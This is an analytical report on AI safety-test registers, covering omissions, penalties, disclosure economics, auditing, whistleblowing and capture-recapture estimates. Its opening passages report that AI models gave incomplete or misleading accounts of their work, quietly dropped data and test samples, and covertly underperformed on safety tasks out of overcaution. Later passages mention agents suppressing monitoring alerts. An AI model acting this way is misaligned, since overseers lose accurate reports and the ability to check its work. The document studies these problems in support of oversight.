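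Developers increasingly ask AI agents to run tests and report the results. Workload won't keep an agent from writing an entry, but its account of what it did may be incomplete. In a November 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the alignment tests.

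OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model gave misleading reports of its work. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says in The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* that the model fell short partly in how it told users about the work it had done.

OpenAI's 4 November 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra is more directly relevant to registers because it concerns safety research. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, and that Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. In other cases, Astra removed some samples from a safety test without clearly explaining why.

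OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, one described as safety research and the other as work on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the other. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release. It said the simplest explanation was that Astra was too cautious, and the gap grew by half when the instructions told Astra to be careful. An over-cautious agent can leave a failed test out of a register just as a deceptive one can.

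In OpenAI's internal records, Astra explicitly decided to give less help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety-related tasks. At that rate, two or three of 1,000 test runs would be affected, which matters because the example's register is missing only five failures. The true rate could be higher, because the figure includes only decisions Astra spelled out in its reasoning. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform and OpenAI's monitors raised no alarm, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

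An agent writes its summary after the test and chooses what to include, while testing software saves each question and answer as the test proceeds. Suppose an agent runs the 200-question virology test but can't load 40 of the questions because a file is missing. The model gets 93 of the other 160 right, and the agent reports a score of 58%, which is a pass. If the model had also answered 38 of the missing 40 correctly, its full score would have been 65.5%, which is a failure. A short program can detect the omission by comparing the 160 questions in the raw log with the 200 in the plan.

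The agent must not be able to change the raw log. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz notes, lists altering evaluation code or results and giving misleading accounts of experiments among the ways a model could corrupt research. The developer should therefore run the testing software under a separate account, so that the agent can start a test but cannot edit the log, choose where it is saved or close the register entry. The agent could still bypass Inspect by writing its own script to query the model directly, unless the model server rejects requests without a run number.

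Few people will read thousands of answers in a raw log, so agents' summaries are still useful. The register should label them as written by an agent, name the model that wrote them and link to the log. The testing software should fill in the result field. Before anyone relies on a summary in a sign-off, a program should check the summary's number of questions, score, errors and retries against the log.

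## Why tests are left out, and what penalties and protections change

Software can create entries automatically, but managers decide whether to install it, and staff can still bypass it. Whether a penalty would help depends on why the entries are missing. It could give a manager who hid a failed test a reason not to do it again, but staff who forgot to record a test need clearer rules and better software.

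### Ordinary causes

The simplest reason tests are left out is haste. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. They quoted a Reuters report in which four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company often runs several evaluations at once, producing so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. The attorneys general were making a case against OpenAI and relied on anonymous sources, but such a workload could easily explain some missing entries.

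Unclear rules have the same effect. A tester who thinks a debugging run needs no entry won't make one. Spreading work across several teams adds to the problem, as it did at Boeing, where staff discussed a repair in one system and kept the official records in another. At an AI developer, the biology and cybersecurity teams may keep separate spreadsheets, and each may assume the other has recorded a test they ran together.

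### Motives for leaving out a test

The most obvious motive for leaving out a test is that a failure can delay a release. A record of the failure can also help someone who later sues the company. A high score can move a model into a stricter category that requires more expensive safeguards, so the developer may prefer to record only a run that stayed just below the limit. Dutch government agencies have a similar incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

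An inspector who has found the missing runs can look at which ones they are. Suppose the five missing failures in the example are the only failures among the 1,000 runs. If the 60 omissions were random, the chance that they would include all five is

(60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996),

or about 1 in 1.5 million. The inspector should still check whether the five runs had something innocent in common, such as a team whose software had stopped sending entries. If they didn't, somebody probably left them out because they failed.

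### Records as evidence in the November 2026 lawsuits

Two lawsuits in November 2026 show why a developer might worry about its records. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from developing more capable models. Much of the case concerns what the companies knew. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the plaintiffs wrote that the defendants "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". They also cited a securities filing from two days earlier, in which Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the entire insurance industry could cover (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

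The nonprofits could make these points from public statements and known incidents, without seeing internal test records. But a failed test recorded in a register would be stronger evidence of what a company knew about a particular model, and when.

California's suit against OpenAI, which followed on 16 November, is more directly about testing. The state says the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards.

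The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta's evidence includes two of OpenAI's own publications. OpenAI disclosed in one that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and found in the other that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified.

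The allegations quoted in news reports concern unsafe testing and misleading statements, not failed tests missing from a register. But the suit could still discourage record-keeping, since OpenAI only had a figure to give the state because it had looked for such incidents.

Leaving a test out of the register is risky too, because other records of it usually survive. The attorneys general who wrote to Altman asked OpenAI to preserve everything related to the safety of its evaluations, including employees' concerns about them, and warned of court penalties for destroying evidence. In its *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's office demanded emails, text messages and meeting notes about the tests that led to the break-in. For any document that no longer exists, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when and why. If investigators find a message about a failed test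 that has no entry in the register, the omission may look like concealment.

A lawsuit might therefore produce a fuller account of the tests than the company would give voluntarily. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), sees this as one possible benefit of California's case. Myrow adds that it depends on the parties not settling before trial. California complains that it has so far received "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times.

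Penalties for destroying evidence do not apply to records nobody made, so a cautious lawyer could tell staff to keep all existing records and write down less in future.

### When an omission pays

A simple model from the economics of law enforcement shows when a developer that cares only about money would leave out a test. Omission pays when

G > p × F + L

Here G is what the developer gains by leaving the test out, p is the chance that someone detects the omission, F is the penalty if they do, and L is any other expected loss, such as damages or lost customers.

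Suppose recording a failed test would delay a release and cost the developer $20 million, and that L is zero. A fine of $3 million, New York's cap for a repeat violation, can't deter the omission even if detection is certain, because the developer would still come out $17 million ahead. A larger fine can deter it if detection is likely enough:

| Fine | Chance of detection above which omission no longer pays |
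|---|---|
| $3 million | None |
| $100 million | 20% |
| $300 million | About 7% |

Other losses can make a small fine more effective. If detection would cost the developer $100 million in cancelled contracts on top of the $3 million fine, the total loss of $103 million would be enough to deter it once the chance of detection exceeded about 19%. A developer with many government customers may therefore fear losing them more than the fine.

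California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total. The court could count far more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would matter much more to a company of its size.

A fine of any size has almost no effect if nobody imposes it. US drug regulators can charge up to $10,000 a day for unreported trial results, but *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data* (2026) describes enforcement as practically nonexistent. Even if the fines were always imposed, a full year at the maximum rate would total $3.65 million, far less than the $20 million in the example.

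The model treats the developer as one person, but a manager may hide a failed test to protect a bonus while the shareholders pay the fine. A penalty on the manager could then deter more than a much larger one on the company, provided the register shows who was responsible. No one knows p either, and a team that has left out tests for years without trouble will probably guess too low.

If the company pays a single fine no matter how many tests are missing, hiding a second failure adds little to its expected cost. The calculation also includes harm to the public only where the developer has to pay for it, so a fine just over $20 million may be far too small for an AI model that could help someone make a weapon. But many researchers would record a failure without any threat of a penalty, because they want to fix the AI model.

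When omissions are accidental, a fine can lead managers to pay for better software, but it can't make a tired tester remember an entry. A very large fine for honest mistakes also gives a tester who discovers her own a reason to keep quiet.

### Whether compulsory disclosure reduces testing

A developer can also avoid both the delay and the fine by not running the test. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* how a duty to disclose can encourage this.

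In one model, each company sells a different product and can pay to find out how much harm that product will cause. Customers can't observe the harm, or tell whether a silent company has a bad result or never tested. If disclosure is voluntary, companies reveal good results and hide bad ones. Customers are only partly suspicious of silence, because some silent companies did not test.

If disclosure is compulsory, a company can no longer hide a bad result, so testing is worth less to it. The value of a test is then

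E(π(h)) − π(E(h))

where h is the harm and π(h) is the profit when customers know that harm. The first term is the average profit over all the possible results. The second is the profit without a test, when customers assume average harm.

These invented figures show the difference for a product that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Profits are in millions of dollars, before the cost of the test.

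| | Compulsory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after a good result | 100 | 100 |
| Profit after a bad result | 20 | 40, by staying silent |
| Average profit with a test | 60 | 70 |
| Profit without a test | 50 | 40 |
| Value of the test | 10 | 30 |

A company that doesn't test earns less under voluntary disclosure because customers suspect it of hiding something. If the test costs $15 million, the company will run it only when disclosure is voluntary. The public then learns of more good results, but not of the bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, depending on the figures.

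Compulsory disclosure can still reduce testing when companies must pay only for harm they cause through carelessness. Under strict liability, where they pay for all harm however careful they were, compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect, because customers expect full compensation and stop caring about the test results.

Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, reached a similar conclusion about medicines. In their model, a drug company can pay for a trial that may show its drug to be as good as a competitor's, show it to be worse, or be inconclusive. The company can hide the result but can't falsify it. The model mainly concerns drugs already on sale, for which many trials are optional.

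A registry lists clinical trials, while a results database records what they found. A compulsory registry alone doesn't stop companies from hiding results, and it discourages trials. If companies can also post results in a voluntary database, they disclose all of them, because doctors will assume that a registered trial without a posted result went badly. But companies gain less from trials under this system, so they run fewer.

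Dahm and colleagues recommend a voluntary database without a registry if doctors can work out which companies would have run a trial, because a company that posts nothing then looks as if it has a bad result. If doctors can't work this out, society has to choose between more trials and better information about each one, and Dahm and colleagues give qualified support to a compulsory registry with a database.

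These models don't fit AI perfectly. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the harm falls on customers, who can refuse to buy, but the victims of an AI system may be outsiders, as Hugging Face was. A confidential register also wouldn't affect customers directly, although a developer might still fear how a regulator or court would use it. Developers run many safety tests because they need the results to improve the model, so the deterrent to testing should be strongest for optional tests that could only bring bad news.

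Evidence from medicine also goes against the prediction. Wang, a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, found that the number of new trials rose significantly, starting a year after the US extended compulsory disclosure of results to trials of unapproved products. This was apparently because companies learned from each other's failures. But the increase came from trials of existing drugs rather than novel ones, so disclosure might still have discouraged some more original research. A confidential AI register would not bring the same benefit unless developers could see some of each other's results.

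The main reply to both models is that the law can require a minimum set of tests as well as disclosure. If a developer must run a virology test before releasing a model, it can't skip the test to avoid a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell accept this in principle, and write that compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control what companies test.

Regulators don't know enough to list every useful test. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but don't have to check whether the smoke is toxic. A list of AI tests would have similar gaps, especially for abilities that nobody expected. Regulators should therefore require tests for the known dangers and make it fairly safe for developers to record the results of anything else they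 try.

### The Gujarat experiment

The chance of detection depends on whether auditors report what they find. In Gujarat, India, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator.

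In the two-year experiment, researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for the new system and left the others under the old one. Under the new system, each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate measurements.

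Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the true share was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The fall was largest at the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

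The experiment is strong evidence that auditors become more honest when their income doesn't depend on pleasing the company. It is less clear which part of the system mattered most, because the researchers introduced central payment, random assignment and repeat checks together.

If the auditor of an AI register depends on the developer for next year's contract, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgently exploring ways to make AI auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

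Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI, since there are few large developers and qualified auditors, but central payment and repeat checks would be easier. A regulator could collect fees from all developers and pay the auditors itself, then send a second team to retrace a random part of the job log. The second team should choose which part, or the developer could prepare those records carefully and neglect the rest.

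### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

A developer that discovers an old omission should have a reason to report it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives companies one through its audit policy, whose current version dates from 2000. EPA penalties have one part that takes back what the company gained from the violation and another that punishes it. A company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and meets seven other conditions does not pay the punitive part. A company that meets every condition except the one on systematic checks pays a quarter of that part.

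The other conditions prevent the most obvious abuses. The company must normally correct the violation within 60 days, and it can't use the policy for repeat violations or ones that caused serious harm. EPA can still collect what the company gained from the violation.

Suppose an AI regulator copied this policy, and the $300 million fine in the example consisted of the $20 million gain and a $280 million punishment. A developer that found its omission through systematic checks and reported it would pay only the $20 million. Staying silent would risk the full $300 million, so reporting would cost less on average if the chance of detection were above about 7%. A developer that found and reported its omission without such checks would pay $20 million plus a quarter of the $280 million, or $90 million, so reporting would cost less only if the chance of detection were above 30%. Developers would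 therefore have a financial reason to search regularly for their own omissions.

The regulator shouldn't waive the $20 million as well. Otherwise a developer could hide a failed test, release the model on time and confess a month later without paying anything. Even if the developer pays, a confession after the release comes too late to inform the approval, so the regulator should also require the people who approved the model to review their decision in light of the failed test.

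An AI regulator would also need to change EPA's condition that denies the discount for violations a company finds through monitoring the law already requires. Otherwise, if an AI law required developers to compare their registers with their job logs, they would get no discount for omissions they found that way.

Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor compared with those EPA found itself, and often concerned paperwork. This is somewhat encouraging for a register, where the violation is a missing record. But developers might still report missing routine tests and keep quiet about tests their systems failed.

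### Limits on using records in court

Lawmakers could also weaken the legal motive for omissions by stopping plaintiffs from using a register in lawsuits. US law similarly bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, although the board's rules allow the use of its investigators' factual reports. This lets investigators give their opinion on the cause of a crash without deciding who pays for it.

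A complete ban would go too far for AI tests. In the example, a person harmed by the model could not use the register to show that the model had failed five tests before release. The developer would also lose one of its reasons to take those failures seriously.

A narrower rule could follow the NTSB's distinction by letting courts use the facts in an entry, such as the version, the conditions and the score, but not a researcher's notes on what might have gone wrong. Researchers could then write openly about a worrying result without giving plaintiffs evidence to use in court. The protection should cover only notes entered in the register at the time of the test. If a run is missing without a good reason, the court could let the jury assume that the model failed, which would give the developer's lawyers a reason to want a complete register.

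Brundage and colleagues recommend a different kind of protection, for outsiders who do safety research and audits in good faith and follow established practices. They also warn against creating a gap in liability. The protection could make it easier for auditors to look for omissions, but it would not reduce the developer's own fear of a lawsuit.

### Protection for people who report omissions

Several employees usually know about a failed test, and any of them could report that it is missing from the register. Suppose ten people know, and each has a 2% chance of telling a regulator, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, which is enough for the $300 million fine to deter the omission. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 5%, and the same fine no longer deters the omission.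 The real figures would differ because colleagues influence each other, but protecting employees can matter as much as raising the fine.

California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger to the public, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. If a developer promised in its safety framework to log every test, an employee who reports an unlogged test could be covered. But the law does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so an employee who tells only them may not have this protection.

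Investigators can also unintentionally discourage employees from recording objections. Alabama's subpoena demands that OpenAI identify everyone who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The names could help the state find witnesses, and the attorneys general separately told OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers. But an employee may hesitate to record an objection in a register if a subpoena could later force the company to name her. A regulator should ask for the objections first and for the names only when it needs them.

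### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

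Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also feared that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

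OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said in a statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They said that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

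Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he says OpenAI may have been justified. A company needs to protect its secrets, including from careless sharing with an evaluator. It can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext to remove a critic, and an outsider can't tell which happened without knowing what the researchers shared.

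The dismissals can affect other employees whichever side is right. Someone at OpenAI who finds a failed test missing from a register now knows that three colleagues who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs, and that one of them says he never learned exactly what he did wrong. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty without revealing anything about the three. It could publish a rule on what staff may show an approved evaluator, including any safety test and its result, and promise written reasons to anyone it dismisses for breaking that rule.

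## How much is missing from existing registers

Haste, unclear rules and fear of lawsuits help explain why tests go missing from a register. No public study appears to have measured how many go missing by comparing an AI developer's internal register with an outside count of its test runs. The closest evidence comes from published test results, government lists of AI systems and audits of hiring software. Researchers have measured the gaps in workplace injury records for much longer, and with better methods.

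| What investigators looked for | How many there should be | How many they found | What else could explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety results for models from nine Chinese developers | 857, if every release had one | 31 | Developers may have tested models without publishing the results |
| AI systems of 70 Dutch government organisations in the public register | 433, if every system needed an entry | About 22 | Many systems may not have needed an entry |
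| AI uses that the US Small Business Administration listed internally in 2024 and should have published | 21 | 0 | Very little |
| Published bias audits from 391 employers in New York City | Unknown, at most 391 | 18 | Many employers may not use software that the law covers |
| Michigan's known workplace injuries and illnesses in the federal survey | 100% | 39% | The sources don't all cover the same cases |

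### Published safety tests of Chinese models

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reported in October 2026 on 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. According to The Indian Express, the researchers could match a published safety result to the specific model for only 31 releases (3.6%), and nine of those had a result by launch. They found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the specific model. The figures are probably from *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier*, a report listed in SemiAnalysis' *Sitemap* (2026).

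Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that researchers searched the model cards, release notes and technical reports of 741 product models and 116 research models. They counted figures and substantive conclusions about harmful output, attempts to get round safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that the developer had tested the model.

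SemiAnalysis also did not extend a flagship model's result to its other sizes and variants. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of only the largest, this method gives a rate of one in eight, or 12.5%, while a count by model family would give 100%. The stricter method is reasonable because a smaller model may behave differently, but it means the 3.6% partly reflects how many variants the companies release. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies on safety, since companies name and divide their versions in different ways.

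The gap only shows how rarely an outsider can find a test result. Some unpublished tests certainly exist, such as those in the security assessments that developers file with China's internet regulator. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, also released safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated nine as medium risk, but most of the results it has reported are anonymised, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Nobody can match an anonymised result to a named model, so it would not have counted.

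DeepSeek is an example of how little an outsider can conclude about whether a model was tested. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the system card for the company's V3.2 model, but noted that DeepSeek might have run some and kept the results private. In a general document on its models, the company says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but these may not have covered V3.2.

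Of the 31 published results, 22 appeared only after launch, too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model on the first day. Late results are a bigger problem with downloadable models, because the developer can't take back the copies if the result is bad.

China's compulsory filing system would not show which of the 857 releases had been tested. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 of its records and found that they list model families, not versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, and few developers file again when they update a model. Even if every family had an entry, the system might not show whether anyone had assessed the latest version.

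The SemiAnalysis report has no comparable figures for US developers. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major models, which suggests a higher US rate for flagships. But a fair comparison would count every US release since 2021 by the same rules, including small and specialised models and every variant of a flagship. The US rate could then be much lower than the best-known system cards suggest.

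### The Dutch algorithm register

Government auditors can get closer to a true total because they can ask each organisation what it uses. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations, and they reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. Only 5% of these were in the government's public Algorithm Register.

Not all the systems had to be in the register, so the other 95% cannot all be counted as omissions. The 433 included 167 experimental systems and 141 that the organisations had stopped using. If those two groups do not overlap, about 125 systems remain, and the 22 registered systems could make up at most about 18% of them. Some of the 125 may also have been exempt, since about two-thirds of the 433 mainly improved internal processes and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses.

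The total may also be too low, because the organisations reported their own systems and a head office may not know about software that one department bought.

According to more recent figures from the Dutch data protection authority, reported by Privacy Web, the register contains 1,000 algorithms. This number can't be meaningfully compared with the 433, because the register also includes municipalities and simple algorithms that don't use AI. The authority's figures on who has registered nothing are more useful. More than half of municipalities and more than three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had no entries. It is hard to believe that more than half of municipalities have no algorithms to register, though an individual one might not. The authority wants the government to make registration compulsory.

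### US federal inventories

Most US federal agencies must publish an annual list of their AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the lists of 23 civilian agencies for the 2022 fiscal year. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, and 15 of those 20 gave incomplete or inaccurate data. Some did not give the stage a project had reached, for example, and two listed uses they later decided were not AI.

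The figure of 15 out of 20 mostly reflects blank fields and wrong entries, so it does not measure how many systems the agencies left out.

The other three agencies reported no uses of AI. One of them was almost certainly the Small Business Administration (SBA). SBA officials believed the agency had nothing to report from 2021 to 2023. But GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, published in May 2026, found that in 2021 the SBA had adopted a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. The officials missed it because they looked for AI only within the office of the chief information officer.

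In 2024, the Small Business Administration (SBA) introduced a form for collecting AI uses from the whole agency, and its internal list grew to 21 uses. The SBA said on its website that it would publish a list by December, but it never did. When the Government Accountability Office asked why, officials could not explain because the agency had kept no record of the key decisions and the responsible staff had left.

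Of the gaps measured for AI, this one has the most conclusive evidence, because it comes from the SBA's own list. None of the 21 uses was public when the agency had a duty to publish them. The list doesn't prove that anybody meant to hide them. By March 2025, the agency had ended or paused all those among the 21 that it had ever put into use.

The SBA published its first list in March 2026, after the late-January deadline. The list has seven uses, all begun in 2025 and still at an early stage. Federal guidance also requires agencies to report uses they ended within the past year, so some of the 21 may have belonged on the list too. GAO recommended that the SBA write down who is responsible for the list and how to compile it, and the agency agreed. US Congress' *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* (2026), a House bill, would make the recommendation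 a legal duty.

Gaps in the lists also make it harder to see how the government's use of AI is changing. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. Much of the increase is probably real, but the total also rises when an agency lists an old system for the first time. The SBA's move from no published uses to seven counts as growth, although it had 21 on its internal list in 2024.

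### Bias audits in New York City

New York City has had a narrower rule since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose job applicants must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tools.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). These percentages are not compliance rates, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 had to publish anything.

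The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means roughly that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule the others. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the tool's score slightly less weight than an interview, and conclude that no audit is needed. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer uses no tool, uses one the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

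The audits that employers did publish also looked unusually good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US discrimination cases, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have avoided publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law did not apply. The published audits are therefore poor evidence about hiring tools in general.

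The New York State Comptroller's office later audited the city's enforcement of the law (*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, 2025). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Both teams checked the same 32 companies, so the difference must come from how they checked. But the 17 are potential cases, and one company can account for several, so dividing 17 by 32 would not give a reliable rate of violations. The result does show that the department's single case was a poor guide to compliance.

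The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it had received only two in about two years. One reason may be that applicants often don't know that software rejected them. Another is that complaints got lost. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% did not reach the department. A regulator that counts complaints about missing safety tests would have the same problem, since the people a test could have protected rarely know it is missing.

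### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

In most of these cases, investigators lacked a reliable total. Capture-recapture can estimate one from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

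For a register of safety tests, the entries are the marked fish. In the example of the developer with 1,000 test runs, the register holds 940. Suppose an inspector asks staff to name runs they remember, without looking at the register, and they name 100. She finds 94 of these in the register. If the 100 are typical, the register holds about 94% of all runs, and the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (940 × 100) / 94 = 1,000.

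Here n₁ is the number of runs in the register, n₂ is the number that staff named, and m is the number on both lists.

Six of the runs that staff named are not in the register, so if those runs took place, the inspector has six proven omissions to investigate. The other 54 are an estimate, and she can't tell from it which tests they were or whether the model failed them. With only 100 named runs, chance alone could easily move the estimate by 20 runs or more.

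The simple formula tends to give too high a total when the lists are short, and it fails completely if they have no entries in common, because it then divides by zero. Douglas Chapman, a statistician, proposed a correction in 1951:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

In the example, this is 941 × 101 / 95 − 1, or about 999, almost the same as the simple formula's result. The choice of formula matters more for short lists, such as sign-offs. If a register has 9 sign-offs and staff name 4, of which 3 match, the simple formula gives 12 and Chapman's gives 11.5. If none match, Chapman's formula gives 49, which is too uncertain to use as an estimate but is still a clear warning that the register is missing sign-offs.

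### When the estimate goes wrong

The method assumes that staff are equally likely to name a registered run and an unregistered one. This may be false, because people remember a run better if they wrote an entry for it, discussed it in a meeting or cited it in a report. If staff mostly recall registered runs, 98 of the 100 they name might be in the register. The estimated total then falls to 940 × 100 / 98, or about 959, and the register appears to be missing 19 runs instead of 60.

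The size of this error follows a simple rule. Let a be the chance that staff name a registered run and b the chance that they name an unregistered one. On average, staff name 940a registered and 60b unregistered runs, so the estimate is about

940 × (940a + 60b) / 940a = 940 + 60 × (b / a).

The estimated number of missing runs is therefore the true number multiplied by b/a. The table shows this for the example, where 60 runs are missing in every row.

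| Chance that staff name an unregistered run, compared with a registered one | Matches among 100 names | Estimated total | Estimated number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About twice as high | 89 | 1,056 | 116 |
| Equal | 94 | 1,000 | 60 |
| About a third as high | 98 | 959 | 19 |
| Zero | 100 | 940 | 0 |

The top row could occur if the inspector asks people to report tests they think are missing, which helps find omissions but is a bad way to estimate their number. The bottom row is more worrying because a perfect match looks like proof of a complete register, but could also mean that staff copied their list from the register or know which tests not to mention.

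Deliberate omissions are therefore the hardest to estimate. Suppose that everyone who knows about the five failed runs keeps quiet, while staff recall all the other runs equally well. The estimate is then about 995, which is close to the true total but leaves out the five runs that matter most.

The other assumptions are easier to check:

- **Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of a test run.** If staff name a run from the day after the inspector copied the register, it will look like an omission.
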